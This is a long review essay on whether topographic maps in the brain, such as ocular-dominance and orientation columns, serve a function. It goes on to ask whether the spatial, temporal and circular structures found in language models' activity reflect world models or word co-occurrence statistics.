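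The simulated neurons had a circular centre and an opposing surround, so they had no preferred orientation of their own. Along the edge of the frame, they preferred stripes at right angles to the edge, as in the imaging data. The pattern changed with the frame when it was a larger circle or a square. In the middle of the stimulus, the neurons had no preference. With much finer stripes, at 0.32 cycles per degree, the preference turned by 90° in both the simulation and the mice. At 0.16 cycles per degree, the simulation had already switched completely, but the maps in the mice were still mixed.

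Kuo and colleagues chose some of the simulated neurons' properties by eye to best match the images, so the agreement shows only that untuned neurons could produce the maps. Recordings of single cells suggest that the colliculus also contains some tuned neurons. A small group of cells kept the same preferred orientation when the spatial frequency changed, and the simulation could reproduce them only when its neurons had elongated, V1-like receptive fields.

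## Comparing animals and models: does the layout do anything?

Even if a map's neurons are tuned to exactly the variable the map is named for, the brain may not use their layout. Researchers have investigated whether it does by comparing animals that have a particular layout with animals that lack it, and by building models in which layouts form. The most debated case is V1's ocular-dominance columns, which group neurons by the eye they respond to more strongly.

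### Columns for the left and right eye

In macaque monkeys, signals from the eyes enter V1 mainly through a middle layer called 4C. Hubel and Wiesel found that virtually every cell in this layer responds to only one eye. Cells that respond to the same eye lie together in stripes, and left-eye stripes alternate with right-eye stripes. Each stripe is about 400 micrometres wide (Takahata, 2024, *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species*). The grouping continues through the layers above and below, although about half of the cells there respond to both eyes.

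The natural proposal is that the columns support depth vision. Suppose a person's eyes are 6 centimetres apart, one object is 50 centimetres away, and another is 2 centimetres behind it. The angle between the two objects then differs by about 0.26° between the two eyes' views. A system can use this difference, called binocular disparity, to judge depth only if it compares matching signals from the two eyes. Researchers at first presumed that this comparison was easier if the two sets of signals stayed separate until they lay side by side in V1. Early surveys seemed to support this, since the species known to have columns were generally thought to have better depth vision than the rest.

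Results from single cells fit the proposal less well. A leading model of disparity tuning implied that a cell's eye preference should correlate with how strongly it responds to disparity. *Ocular dominance predicts neither strength nor class of disparity selectivity* (Read and Cumming, 2004) tested this in primate V1 with random-dot patterns. Eye preference predicted neither how strongly a cell was tuned to disparity nor which type of tuning it had, so a map of eye preference is not also a map of depth. The columns might still help deliver the signals that depth-tuned cells compare, but testing that requires animals without columns.

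### Squirrel monkeys with and without columns

Squirrel monkeys, small primates from Central and South America, offer an unusual comparison because some have columns much like a macaque's and others have none. In at least one animal, the columns covered only part of V1.

Adams and Horton (2006), in *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, used this variation to ask what columns contribute. They recorded from single cells outside layer 4C in nine squirrel monkeys, then labelled any columns in layer 4C to relate each animal's cells to its layout. These cells were more likely than a macaque's to respond to either eye, whether or not the squirrel monkey had columns. In three animals without columns, they also recorded within layer 4C, where 20% of the cells responded to one eye only.

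Single-eye tuning therefore doesn't depend on the grouping. *Ocular dominance columns in New World monkeys* (Livingstone, 1996) had already reported left-eye and right-eye cells intermixed in layer 4C of a normal squirrel monkey. Most of the cells recorded there were driven by one eye, a much higher proportion than 20%. With so few animals, the difference could reflect individual variation or how each laboratory classified cells, but both studies show that cells can prefer an eye without lying next to others that prefer it.

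Livingstone also saw clear columns in squirrel monkeys that she had made strabismic (cross-eyed or wall-eyed) within weeks of birth, and suggested that early activity shapes the columns. Adams and Horton repeated the comparison with more animals. All five strabismic monkeys had well-developed columns, but so did some of the 16 untreated monkeys. Other untreated monkeys had none. Adams and Horton concluded that this natural variation made it impossible to say whether strabismus had any effect.

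In *The cortical column*, a review published the year before the nine-animal study, Horton and Adams (2005) concluded that the column in general "may have no function". Half a century of searching had found no visual ability that appeared to require ocular-dominance columns. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, they based their case on ambiguities in the concept and conflicting evidence as well as comparisons between species.

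### What a missing layout can show

If an animal without columns sees depth normally, columns are not necessary for seeing depth, but showing this requires checking for columns and testing depth perception in the same animal. The usual evidence is a report that V1 neurons in a squirrel monkey could signal disparity. Takahata points out that the report was based on one monkey and that nobody checked whether it had columns.

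Even a complete experiment would leave open whether columns help the animals that have them. A monkey without columns might reach the same acuity with longer connections, more neurons or a longer period of learning. An experimenter would have to measure connection length, neuron count and learning time as well as acuity to detect such a benefit.

A reported absence can also result from a failure of the method. Researchers long thought that marmosets lose their columns as they grow up. *Monocular inhibition reveals temporal and spatial changes in gene expression* describes silencing one eye in 11 adult marmosets and staining V1 for genes that neurons switch on when they fire. All 11 had clear columns, although optical imaging by several groups had failed to find them reliably. Owl monkeys and galagos, also once listed as lacking columns, are now listed as having them.

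This more sensitive test also found no columns in squirrel monkeys. Li, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, removed one eye from three squirrel monkeys, silenced one eye with a toxin in two more, and stained for the same kind of genes. Layer 4 looked uniform in all five. The toxin had no visible effect on the relay station between eye and cortex, so most of the evidence comes from the three monkeys that lost an eye.

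Li and colleagues did find patches of strong gene activity in other layers, in the same places as the "blobs" that a stain for metabolic activity reveals in V1. If the blobs had belonged to one eye, the active patches should have lined up with them in one hemisphere and fallen between them in the other. They lined up in both, so the patches probably have nothing to do with eye preference.

Textbooks held for decades that rodents have no columns, but pigmented rats turn out to have patches of V1 dominated by the eye on the same side of the head. Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025), in *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, then found a similar arrangement in nine mice. They showed gratings to each eye separately and gave every neuron an index from −1 (responds only to the eye on the same side) to +1 (responds only to the opposite eye). The index averaged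 0.31 in layer 4 but fell to −0.07 near the centres of certain clusters, which were about 160 micrometres across.

To check that the clusters were not just the edge of the region where both eyes' views overlap, Goltstein and colleagues swapped the values of pairs of neurons a short distance apart. Swapping preserves any broad trend across the cortex but destroys fine structure, and it weakened the clusters. The same grouping continued in the layers above and below. But an average eye preference near zero means a cluster contains a mixture of preferences, so it could equally be a region for combining input from the two eyes within a cortex that mostly serves the opposite eye.

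Takahata takes the rat's patches as a reason to reconsider whether columns are useful. The patches occur in Brown Norway rats, the strain closest to wild ones, and they interrupt the map of the visual field in an area that is already small, which suggests that they have some benefit that offsets the disruption. This is weak evidence, because a by-product that does little harm can persist under selection. Albino rats lack the patches, but comparing the two strains wouldn't isolate the patches' effect. Albino rodents have fewer fibres running from each eye to the same side of the brain, and in albino rats the two eyes' maps of the visual field don't line up. If albino rats had poor depth vision, the missing patches would be only one possible cause.

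Goltstein and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove columns experimentally without damaging the surrounding circuit, so they propose using natural variation between mice. Mice judge distances partly from binocular cues, and they differ in how clearly their V1 is clustered, so researchers could test whether mice with clearer clusters judge depth better. A correlation wouldn't prove that clustering helps, because whatever strengthens the clusters might also improve vision in another way.

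### Scattered orientation, and vision in auditory cortex

The same mice had no comparable order for orientation. Goltstein and colleagues represented the preferred orientations near each point as arrows and averaged them. The averaged arrow has a length of 1 if the neighbours agree completely and 0 if their preferences cancel. Its mean length was about 0.12, compared with 0.10 after shuffling. Neither kind of order therefore depends on the other.

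| Animal | Grouping by eye in V1 | Grouping by orientation in V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque | Stripes about 400 micrometres wide | Orderly map |
| Marmoset | Columns in all 11 adults tested with gene staining | Orderly map |
| Tree shrew | Separate layers for the eyes, no columns | Orderly map |
| Pigmented rat | Patches where the eyes' views overlap | None found |
| Mouse | Small clusters, less distinct than in the rat | None found |

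Rodents' orientation-tuned neurons are scattered but still sharply tuned, so Wilson and Bednar infer that rodents can presumably tell edges apart by orientation about as well as animals with orderly maps do. The scattered neurons plausibly carry enough information for this, but mice and monkeys differ so much in overall acuity that we would learn little about layout by comparing their performance.

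An experiment on ferrets shows that an orientation map depends little on the tissue in which it forms. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported in 2000 that they had rerouted fibres from the eyes early in life so that visual signals drove what would normally become auditory cortex, and maps of visual orientation formed there. An anatomist who labelled the area by its location would have wrongly expected the map to be ordered by sound frequency.

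The incoming signals produced the rerouted map through a process that visual and auditory cortex evidently share. This suggests that general rules of growth and learning sort whatever input the cortex receives. It doesn't show that the sorted arrangement is useful, but models of those rules let us ask what would happen without it.

### A map that forms by itself

Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing map, published in 1982, is the simplest such model. Neurons sit on a sheet, and each has a list of connection strengths, one for every input unit. The model repeats two steps for many input patterns:

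1. Find the neuron whose connection strengths best match the input.
2. Change the connections of that neuron, and of the neurons near it on the sheet, so that they match the input more closely.

An invented example with four neurons in a row, A to D, shows what each step does. To keep the arithmetic short, let one number, the preferred tilt, stand for each neuron's whole list of connections. The model sees edges tilted at 10°, 70°, 30° and 50°, in that order, again and again. If the edge has tilt x, the winner is the neuron whose preference w is closest to x. The winner and its immediate neighbours then move halfway towards the edge's tilt:

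w → w + ½ (x − w).

The neurons start with preferences of 35°, 70°, 10° and 50°. The first edge, at 10°, matches C exactly, so C wins and stays where it is. Its neighbours move, B from 70° to 40° and D from 50° to 30°. The table gives the preferences after each full round of four edges. After the fourth round, the model stops moving the neighbours and only the winner learns. (Practical versions shrink the neighbourhood gradually.)

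| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 35.0° | 70.0° | 10.0° | 50.0° |
| After round 1 | 51.3° | 52.5° | 35.0° | 30.0° |
| After round 2 | 55.3° | 55.6° | 38.1° | 25.0° |
| After round 3 | 62.7° | 56.4° | 44.3° | 36.9° |
| After round 4 | 58.2° | 48.3° | 39.3° | 26.7° |
| After many more rounds, winner only | 70° | 50° | 30° | 10° |
| Same start, neighbours never moved | 30° | 70° | 10° | 50° |

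By the third round, the preferences fall steadily from A to D, and they stay in order as they spread out to match the four tilts. In the last row, where the neighbour rule was never applied, each neuron has settled on the tilt nearest to its starting value. The correlation C, used earlier to measure order in the bat maps, is 1 for the orderly row and −0.8 for the last row, where adjacent neurons differ more than distant ones.

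Removing the neighbour rule removes the map but keeps the tuning. Both final rows contain one neuron for each tilt, so anyone who knows the four preferences can tell the tilt of an edge equally well from either row. To use a decoder fitted to one row on the other, you would only need to rearrange its weights.

Larger models behave the same way. Wilson and Bednar describe clustering algorithms that resemble Kohonen's but have no neighbourhood, and that still produce realistic receptive fields (the image patterns to which V1 cells respond). Models that keep only a few neurons active at a time, or that make the neurons' activities statistically independent, also produce them. All of these models involve competition, which prevents the neurons from all learning the same pattern.

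Wilson and Bednar argue that brains have the neighbour rule because it reduces the amount of information genes must specify. In more biological versions of the model, such as LISSOM and GCAL, each neuron excites those nearby and inhibits those further away, which produces patches of activity without a central mechanism to pick the winner. Genes need to specify only these local rules, and input from the animal's surroundings determines the rest. Frequent inputs also end up with more space on the map. On this account, competition among neurons is useful because it fits their tuning to the environment, and the map is a by-product of keeping the competition local.

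### Short wires, travel times and spontaneous patterns

Textbooks usually explain that maps reduce wiring. If neurons with similar preferences need to be connected, placing them together shortens the connections. In the four-neuron example, suppose each neuron connects to those with the next tilt up and down, which makes three links. The links total 3 steps in the orderly row and 7 in the disorderly row.

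Koulakov and Chklovskii (2001), whose model Wilson and Bednar examine, did this for a whole sheet of neurons. They set how many connections each neuron should have to neurons with similar and different preferred orientations, then repeatedly changed those preferences at random, mostly keeping changes that shortened the wiring. When neurons connected almost exclusively to others like themselves, the shortest layout resembled the maps of cats and monkeys. When they connected equally to all orientations, the shortest layout was a random scatter like a rodent's. In the four-neuron example, order saves no wire if every neuron connects to every other, because both rows use 10 steps.

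Wilson and Bednar consider this explanation incomplete because it assumes that neurons with similar tuning should be connected. It explains why these neurons lie close together once they are connected, but not what the connections are for. It also implies that the layout doesn't affect the computation, unless the time signals take to travel matters.

Travel time does matter in place coding, a scheme that Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948. Suppose that event A triggers a signal at one end of a row of neurons and event B triggers one at the other end. The signals travel towards each other, and a neuron fires only if both reach it together. If the row has length L, the signals travel at speed v, and B happens a time Δ after A, they meet at a distance

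x = ½ (L + vΔ)

from A's end. Take a row 1 millimetre long and fibres that conduct at 10 centimetres per second, about as slow as Wilson and Bednar report for some cortical fibres. Simultaneous events activate the neuron in the middle. If B comes 4 milliseconds later, the signals meet at 0.7 millimetres. If it comes more than 10 milliseconds later, they don't meet within the row.

In Jeffress's scheme, moving the neurons would ruin the computation, because a neuron's position determines which delay makes it fire. Its position would therefore be direct evidence of what it encodes. The scheme has been most successful in explaining how barn owls locate sounds from the difference in arrival time at the two ears, and Wilson and Bednar think it could also work between the whisker regions of rodent cortex.

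Wilson and Bednar reject the travel-time account as a general explanation because it needs distance in the tissue to correspond to distance in the feature, which is possible for only one or two dimensions at a time. Orientation maps contain pinwheels, points around which all the preferred orientations are arranged like spokes. Measuring an edge's rotation speed from travel times would require signals to travel in circles around these points. Wilson and Bednar knew of no concrete computation in mammalian cortex that had been shown to need a continuous map.

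Reaction-diffusion models explain the pattern without assuming that it has a function. Alan Turing showed in 1952 how two interacting chemicals can produce regular spots or stripes. One chemical, the activator, increases the production of both nearby, while the other, the inhibitor, reduces it over a wider area. A slight excess of activator grows into a peak, and the inhibitor prevents other peaks from forming close to it, so they form farther away. In cortex, short-range excitation and longer-range inhibition could have the same effect.

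Ermentrout, Simons and Land (2009) applied these dynamics to the fibres entering a single whisker region, which they treated as a disc. As they enlarged the disc, the pattern changed from one resembling a coffee bean to a Mercedes badge, a baseball and finally a bullseye. When they used the outlines of real whisker regions, the model's patterns closely matched those in the tissue. Each pattern depended on the region's size and outline, so someone who looked for a stimulus variable to explain the difference between a coffee bean and a bullseye would be misled.

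Fred Wolf's 2005 model of orientation maps adds long-range inhibition that is strongest between neurons with similar preferred orientations. Kaschube and colleagues used it to derive that the number of pinwheels should approach π in a square whose side is the spacing between neighbouring patches with the same preference. A spacing of 0.8 millimetres, for example, would give π / 0.8², or about 4.9, pinwheels per square millimetre. They measured maps in tree shrews, bush babies and ferrets, whose lineages separated up to 65 million years ago, and the densities, scaled by each map's spacing, converged on π.

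The model predicts π from the way the map forms, without assuming that the pattern has any benefit, so the agreement between distant relatives need not mean that the pattern is useful. The GCAL model also reaches π, so the figure supports this family of models without favouring any one of them. Wilson and Bednar conclude that evolution may have favoured the long-range connections, which could help an animal to follow a broken contour or notice an odd element in a scene, and that the pinwheels arose as a by-product.

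### A use for nearby neurons that respond alike

Wilson and Bednar claim only that none of the four explanations requires the pattern to be useful, not that they have proved maps useless. They mention one promising candidate for a use. V1 contains complex cells, which respond to an edge of a certain orientation anywhere within a small region. Several models build a complex cell by adding up nearby simple cells, which respond to a narrower range of positions. If the complex cell takes input from all its neighbours, they must share an orientation, or the sum would lose its selectivity for orientation. They must also differ in preferred position, so that the complex cell responds across the whole region. Continuity in orientation and disorder in position would then both have a purpose.

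Mendini, Mangan and Wilson (2024) gave a more general reply in *Topological maps are for robust and wiring-efficient dimensionality reduction*, nine years after Wilson co-wrote the sceptical review. In their simulations, short-range excitation between neurons with similar tuning reduces the number of independent ways the population's activity varies and makes that activity less sensitive to noise. They argue that maps keep these connections short.

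Neurons can reduce noise by sharing signals. For example, if four neurons receive the same signal, each with independent noise of size σ, the average of their responses has noise of σ/√4, or half as much. Averaging also blurs differences among the four, but this does little harm if they were already nearly redundant.

This result gives a reason to connect neurons that respond alike, which the wiring explanation lacked. It comes from a conference abstract about computational models, so it still needs to be tested in animals. If it is correct, the robustness comes from the connections, and the layout keeps those connections short. An orderly map would then be evidence that similar neurons excite one another, but it would not identify the variable in which they are similar.

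### Networks trained to have a layout

With artificial networks, an experimenter can include or omit the pressure towards order and compare the results. The usual method gives every unit a position on a sheet and trains the network to minimise

L = L_task + α L_space,

where L_task measures errors on the task, L_space is large when nearby units differ, and α sets how much the layout counts. When α is zero, the position of a unit has no effect on training, and any order on the sheet is accidental.

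For the same four neurons, let the extra term, L_space, be the sum of the squared differences between adjacent preferences. The disorderly row, with preferences of 30°, 70°, 10° and 50°, scores 40² + 60² + 40² = 6,800. Sorting the neurons reduces this to 3 × 20² = 1,200 without changing how any of them responds, so task performance is unaffected. Reducing the penalty further requires changing the preferences themselves. If they shrink to 55°, 45°, 35° and 25°, the penalty falls to 300, but no neuron is tuned to the extremes. If all four prefer 40°, the penalty is zero and the row can't distinguish one tilt from another.

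A weak penalty can therefore produce order with little or no loss of task performance, but a strong enough one must eventually interfere with the task. Good performance in a network with a brain-like layout shows that the layout helped only if an otherwise matched network trained without the penalty does worse. Even then, the advantage would have to come from altered connections and tuning, because a trained unit's position doesn't affect the network's output.

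Deb and colleagues' networks developed brain-like layouts from a smoothness term that did not specify orientation, object category or any other quantity to be mapped. Ranka and colleagues found that topographic training made the layout of a network's causal circuits, the units that drive its outputs, more compact, but did not make individual units easier to identify with a single feature.

A general pressure pushes neighbouring units to be similar, but the training data, the task and the rest of the network determine what they are similar in. In the rerouted ferrets, this depended on which sense organ supplied the signals. The units of an ordinary network have no spatial layout, so the circles and maps that researchers find in language models must come from the geometry of the activity.

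## Maps inside language models and the statistics of text

A language model has no senses and learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, yet its internal activity carries information about where cities are and when people lived. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) prompted the current debate about whether such a model contains a map of the world. The main rival explanation, which researchers worked out in detail in 2026, is that the orderly structure in the model's activity comes from how often words occur near one another.

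### Coordinates, dates and circles

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places, historical figures and other items through Llama-2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). For each name they recorded the activity at the last token, the word or word fragment that ends the name. They then fitted a linear probe by finding the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

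Each row of A holds the activity for one name, and Y holds the known coordinates or dates. The second term penalises large weights to limit overfitting. The usual score for such a probe is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the probe's estimate and ȳ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0.

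*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives the original scores as 0.88 to 0.91 for the coordinates of places around the world and 0.79 to 0.84 for the death years of historical figures. Gurnee and Tegmark took their results as evidence that the models had learned more than superficial statistics, and called what they found "the basic ingredients of a world model".

Other researchers found representations whose shapes match other subjects. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reported that two models use such circles for sums like "five months after November". In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) decoded the positions of stars and constellations from models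 with about 100 billion parameters. The better models had median errors of 12° to 21° on the sky.

### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, looked for the source of these shapes in a much simpler system, the static word embedding. It gives each word one fixed vector, and training pulls together the vectors of words that often occur close together in text. They build on an earlier result that this training approximately factorises a table M with one row and one column for every word:

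M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

Here P_i is the frequency of word i, and P_ij is the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. If the two words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_i P_j and M_ij would be zero. A positive M_ij means the words occur together more often than they would by chance. Training adjusts the vectors w to bring w_i · w_j as close as possible to M_ij.

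The central assumption is that the entry for two months depends only on the gap between them. January and February then have the same entry as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Number the months from 0 to 11 and write C(d) for the entry at a gap of d months, counting round the end of the year. The part of M that concerns months is

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | … | Dec |
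|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | C(0) | C(1) | C(2) | … | C(1) |
| Feb | C(1) | C(0) | C(1) | … | C(2) |
| Mar | C(2) | C(1) | C(0) | … | C(3) |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Dec | C(1) | C(2) | C(3) | … | C(0) |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table a circulant matrix. Its eigenvectors, the patterns it only stretches or shrinks, are always waves.

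To see why, multiply the table by a wave that completes k cycles in a year, with the value cos(2πkj/12) at month j. The result at month i is

Σ_d C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/12) = cos(2πki/12) Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12) − sin(2πki/12) Σ_d C(d) sin(2πkd/12).

The last sum is zero, because C is the same for a gap forwards and a gap backwards while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a constant,

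λ_k = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12).

The sine wave with the same k has the same constant. Factorising M therefore gives month j a pair of coordinates for each k from 1 to 5,

√(λ_k/6) · (cos(2πkj/12), sin(2πkj/12)).

For k = 1, these are the coordinates of twelve points on a circle, 30° apart and in calendar order.

How visible the circle is depends on how large λ₁ is compared with the other eigenvalues. As an invented example, suppose C(0) = 1 and C halves with each extra month of separation. The table shows the result after subtracting the average vector, which removes the constant wave (k = 0).

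| Cycles per year (k) | λ_k | Share of the spread | Angle from one month to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 43.9% | 30° |
| 2 | 0.98 | 21.8% | 60° |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13.5% | 90° |
| 4 | 0.42 | 9.3% | 120° |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.0% | 150° |
| 6 | 0.33 | 3.6% | 180° |

The slowest wave has the largest share because neighbouring months have similar values on it and large entries in M. Researchers usually plot the two directions in which the vectors vary most, so they see the circle. A third direction adds part of the k = 2 wave, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

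Real text comes close to this. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured month pairs in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average entry for each gap between months accounted for 87% of the variation among individual pairs. Successive months were typically 31° apart on the first circle and 66° apart on the second, compared with the predicted 30° and 60°. Karkada and colleagues found the same shape in embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words and in Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter language model. The static vector for "May" is out of place because the word is also a verb. In the language model, "May" is in the correct position on the circle when the prompt mentions months, which resolves the ambiguity.

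The same reasoning covers timelines and maps. Years don't wrap round, so their vectors form an open curve, again built from waves. A weighted sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can read a date or a latitude from the vectors. Each faster wave improves the approximation. On a timeline, doubling the number of waves roughly halves the squared error, while halving it on a two-dimensional map takes about four times as many waves. We should therefore expect a probe to recover coordinates from any vectors trained on text in which nearby places occur together.

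### Deleting the evidence about months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on months occurring together by deleting those co-occurrences from the Wikipedia table. They set the entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for unrelated words, and left all other entries alone. They describe this as equivalent to removing every sentence that mentions two months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order, on axes chosen without "May". The products of the month vectors even came close to the deleted entries.

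The explanation is that the rest of the vocabulary is seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that each word i has a favourite time of year t_i and that its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P_i [1 + g(t − t_i)],

where g is a bump centred on zero. Averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j [1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

so the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words, and not just two months, depends only on the gap between their favourite times. The circle is then a property of a large part of the table. The deleted block has 144 entries out of 625 million, and its loss barely alters the main waves.

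The result depends on compression. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors could in principle reproduce the zeros, and the circle of months would disappear. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, they can capture only the strongest patterns. A smaller experiment supports the explanation about seasonal words. The twelve months and ten highly seasonal words were enough to rebuild the circle without any month-to-month entries. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not rebuild it.

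After the deletion, "months that people mention together" no longer describes what shapes the circle, and "time of year" is a better label. But the experiment can't separate the date from the season. In purely Australian text, "December" would lie near "beach" and "July" near "ski", and the months would probably form the same circle, turned by half a year relative to the seasonal words.

### Chords and stars

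Storan and colleagues generalised the argument to any set of words whose co-occurrences stay the same under some group of transformations, such as rotations or reflections. One of their tests used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving every chord up or down in pitch by the same amount, or reflecting the chords so that major and minor swapped, left the co-occurrence statistics roughly unchanged. A co-occurrence table with exactly this symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in the real table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure.

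The chord vectors also formed circles, but not in order of pitch. The strongest wave had k = 5, so chords one semitone apart sit 150° apart. Chords a fifth apart (seven semitones) sit 7 × 150° = 1,050° apart, which is 30° short of three full turns, so they are neighbours. The major chords therefore run C, G, D, A and so on, in the circle of fifths that music students learn. This order reflects which chords composers use together, so an observer who reasonably expected position on the circle to represent pitch would get the order wrong.

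For the stars, the relevant transformations are rotations of the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the spherical counterparts of waves. The three slowest-varying harmonics give the coordinates of an ordinary globe, and the next five add finer patterns. Storan and colleagues found this sequence in five of the seven models that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had examined. In one with 123 billion parameters, the globe matched the objects' true positions with a score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled.

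Storan and colleagues then looked for the same globe in text. Four astronomy books, totalling 131,000 words, gave a match of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. In simulations, the match reached the model's level with 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind. This is suggestive, but they had chosen the four books from 24 because word co-occurrence in them already correlated with position in the sky. At the 5% threshold they used, about one of the 24 would pass by chance. A general sample of Wikipedia, 130 times as long, showed no correlation. The theorems also apply only to word embeddings, and they acknowledge that extending them to language models rests on observation.

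### How much static vectors can do

If word statistics can produce maps, a probe's success on a language model means little until someone has tried the same probe on plain word vectors. Many published tests lack this comparison. For example, in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtract the vectors of early texts from those of late texts and rank other texts along the resulting axis. They applied this to American presidents' State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 and took the chronological order they recovered as evidence that the embeddings contain reliable information about time. But the vocabulary of speeches also changes over three decades. They repeated the analysis within each political party, which controls for differences between the parties but not for this change in vocabulary.

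Barenholtz ran the missing comparison on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, using the same kind of probe and the same training and test split. The simplest baseline, an average of the static vectors of the words in a name, explained about half the variance, with R² between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death.

A word average is the same for Perth in Scotland and Perth in Australia. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is trained on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. These entity vectors were available for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The table compares all the representations on the test items that have an entity vector. Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B are language models from 2023.

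| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

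By R², the entity vectors match Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2 on year of death. They beat Pythia on year of death and fall 0.11 short of Llama-2 on coordinates. They compare less well on median error, which for places is twice Pythia's even though the R² is the same. R² squares the errors, so a few very large misses can cancel the benefit of many small ones.

To find out what in the static vectors lets a probe recover longitude, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were most similar to those of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to American universities such as "purdue". None of these words is a coordinate, but similarity to many of them correlates with longitude, at up to 0.45.

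Clues of this kind identify a country or region better than a point on a map, and most of the probes' success comes from identifying the country or region. A predictor given only each place's true country, and guessing that country's average position, would score an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. One given only the century of a figure's death would score almost 1.00. So a model can reach a very high R² without ordering anything within a country or a century. Llama-2's estimates ordered places within countries better than the others, but the correlations were only 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude. The entity vectors reached 0.25 and 0.11. Within centuries, no representation exceeded 0.14.

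These correlations may understate the geographic information in Llama-2's activity. When Barenholtz removed the part of that activity that a country label could predict, R² fell to about zero, as expected. But a new probe trained on the remaining activity ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Fitting the original probe had presumably favored weights that distinguish countries, because doing so reduces the total error most. Also removing what the static word vectors could predict beyond the country label lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of this finer order could not be recovered linearly from the word vectors.

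Barenholtz also tested whether probes trained on four continents could estimate coordinates on a fifth, with a different continent held out in each round. Every representation did worse than guessing the average. R² ranged from −0.94 to −0.22 for the word vectors and language models, and was −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude for the entity vectors. When the Americas were held out, Llama-2's typical error in longitude was about 150°. The language models had a small advantage when periods of history were held out. R² was 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2, compared with −0.27 for the entity vectors and −0.11 and −0.16 for the two sets of word vectors.

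The probe's failure on held-out continents is evidence against a simple linear map of the whole globe, but weaker evidence against any map at all. When the Americas are held out, the probe has to extrapolate, because most of their longitudes lie outside the range of the other continents. If the activity encodes longitude in waves, as the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts, weights that fit one stretch of a wave will not fit the next, even if the full set of waves represents longitude accurately.

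Barenholtz applied the same baseline to claims that language models represent pain and emotions. Averaged word vectors ranked a sentence about pain above a matched control 85 to 88% of the time, compared with 91 to 100% for 25 language models. The averaged vectors could also classify stories by emotion when the writer had avoided naming it, because stories about grief, for example, share vocabulary.

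These results don't show that language models lack a model of the world, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that they show this. The entity vectors have an unfair advantage, because someone has already identified which place a name like Perth refers to, and because they come from Wikipedia, the source of the test items. But averages of word vectors ignore word order, so they understate what word statistics can provide. The largest model in the comparison has seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may do better within countries or across continents.

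### Positions in a described scene

Static word vectors are a poor alternative explanation when the text describes a scene, because word order then matters. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a Llama-3.2 model short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the description names it.

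The activity for the objects is more informative. It clustered by the first object's position, and the second object's activity was roughly the mirror image. An average of static vectors is the same for "The cup is above the table" and "The table is above the cup", so it could not produce this difference. The model must at least combine the relation with each object's role in the sentence.

Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether directions add up as they do in real space. They added the average activity for "above" to that for "right" and compared the sum with the activity for "diagonally above and to the right". The angle between the sum and the diagonal's activity, averaged over four diagonals, was 67° in the full activity and 6° within a few dimensions chosen to capture the spatial relations. The agreement in those dimensions supports a spatial code, but the larger angle means that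 the activity for a diagonal differs a great deal from the sum outside them.

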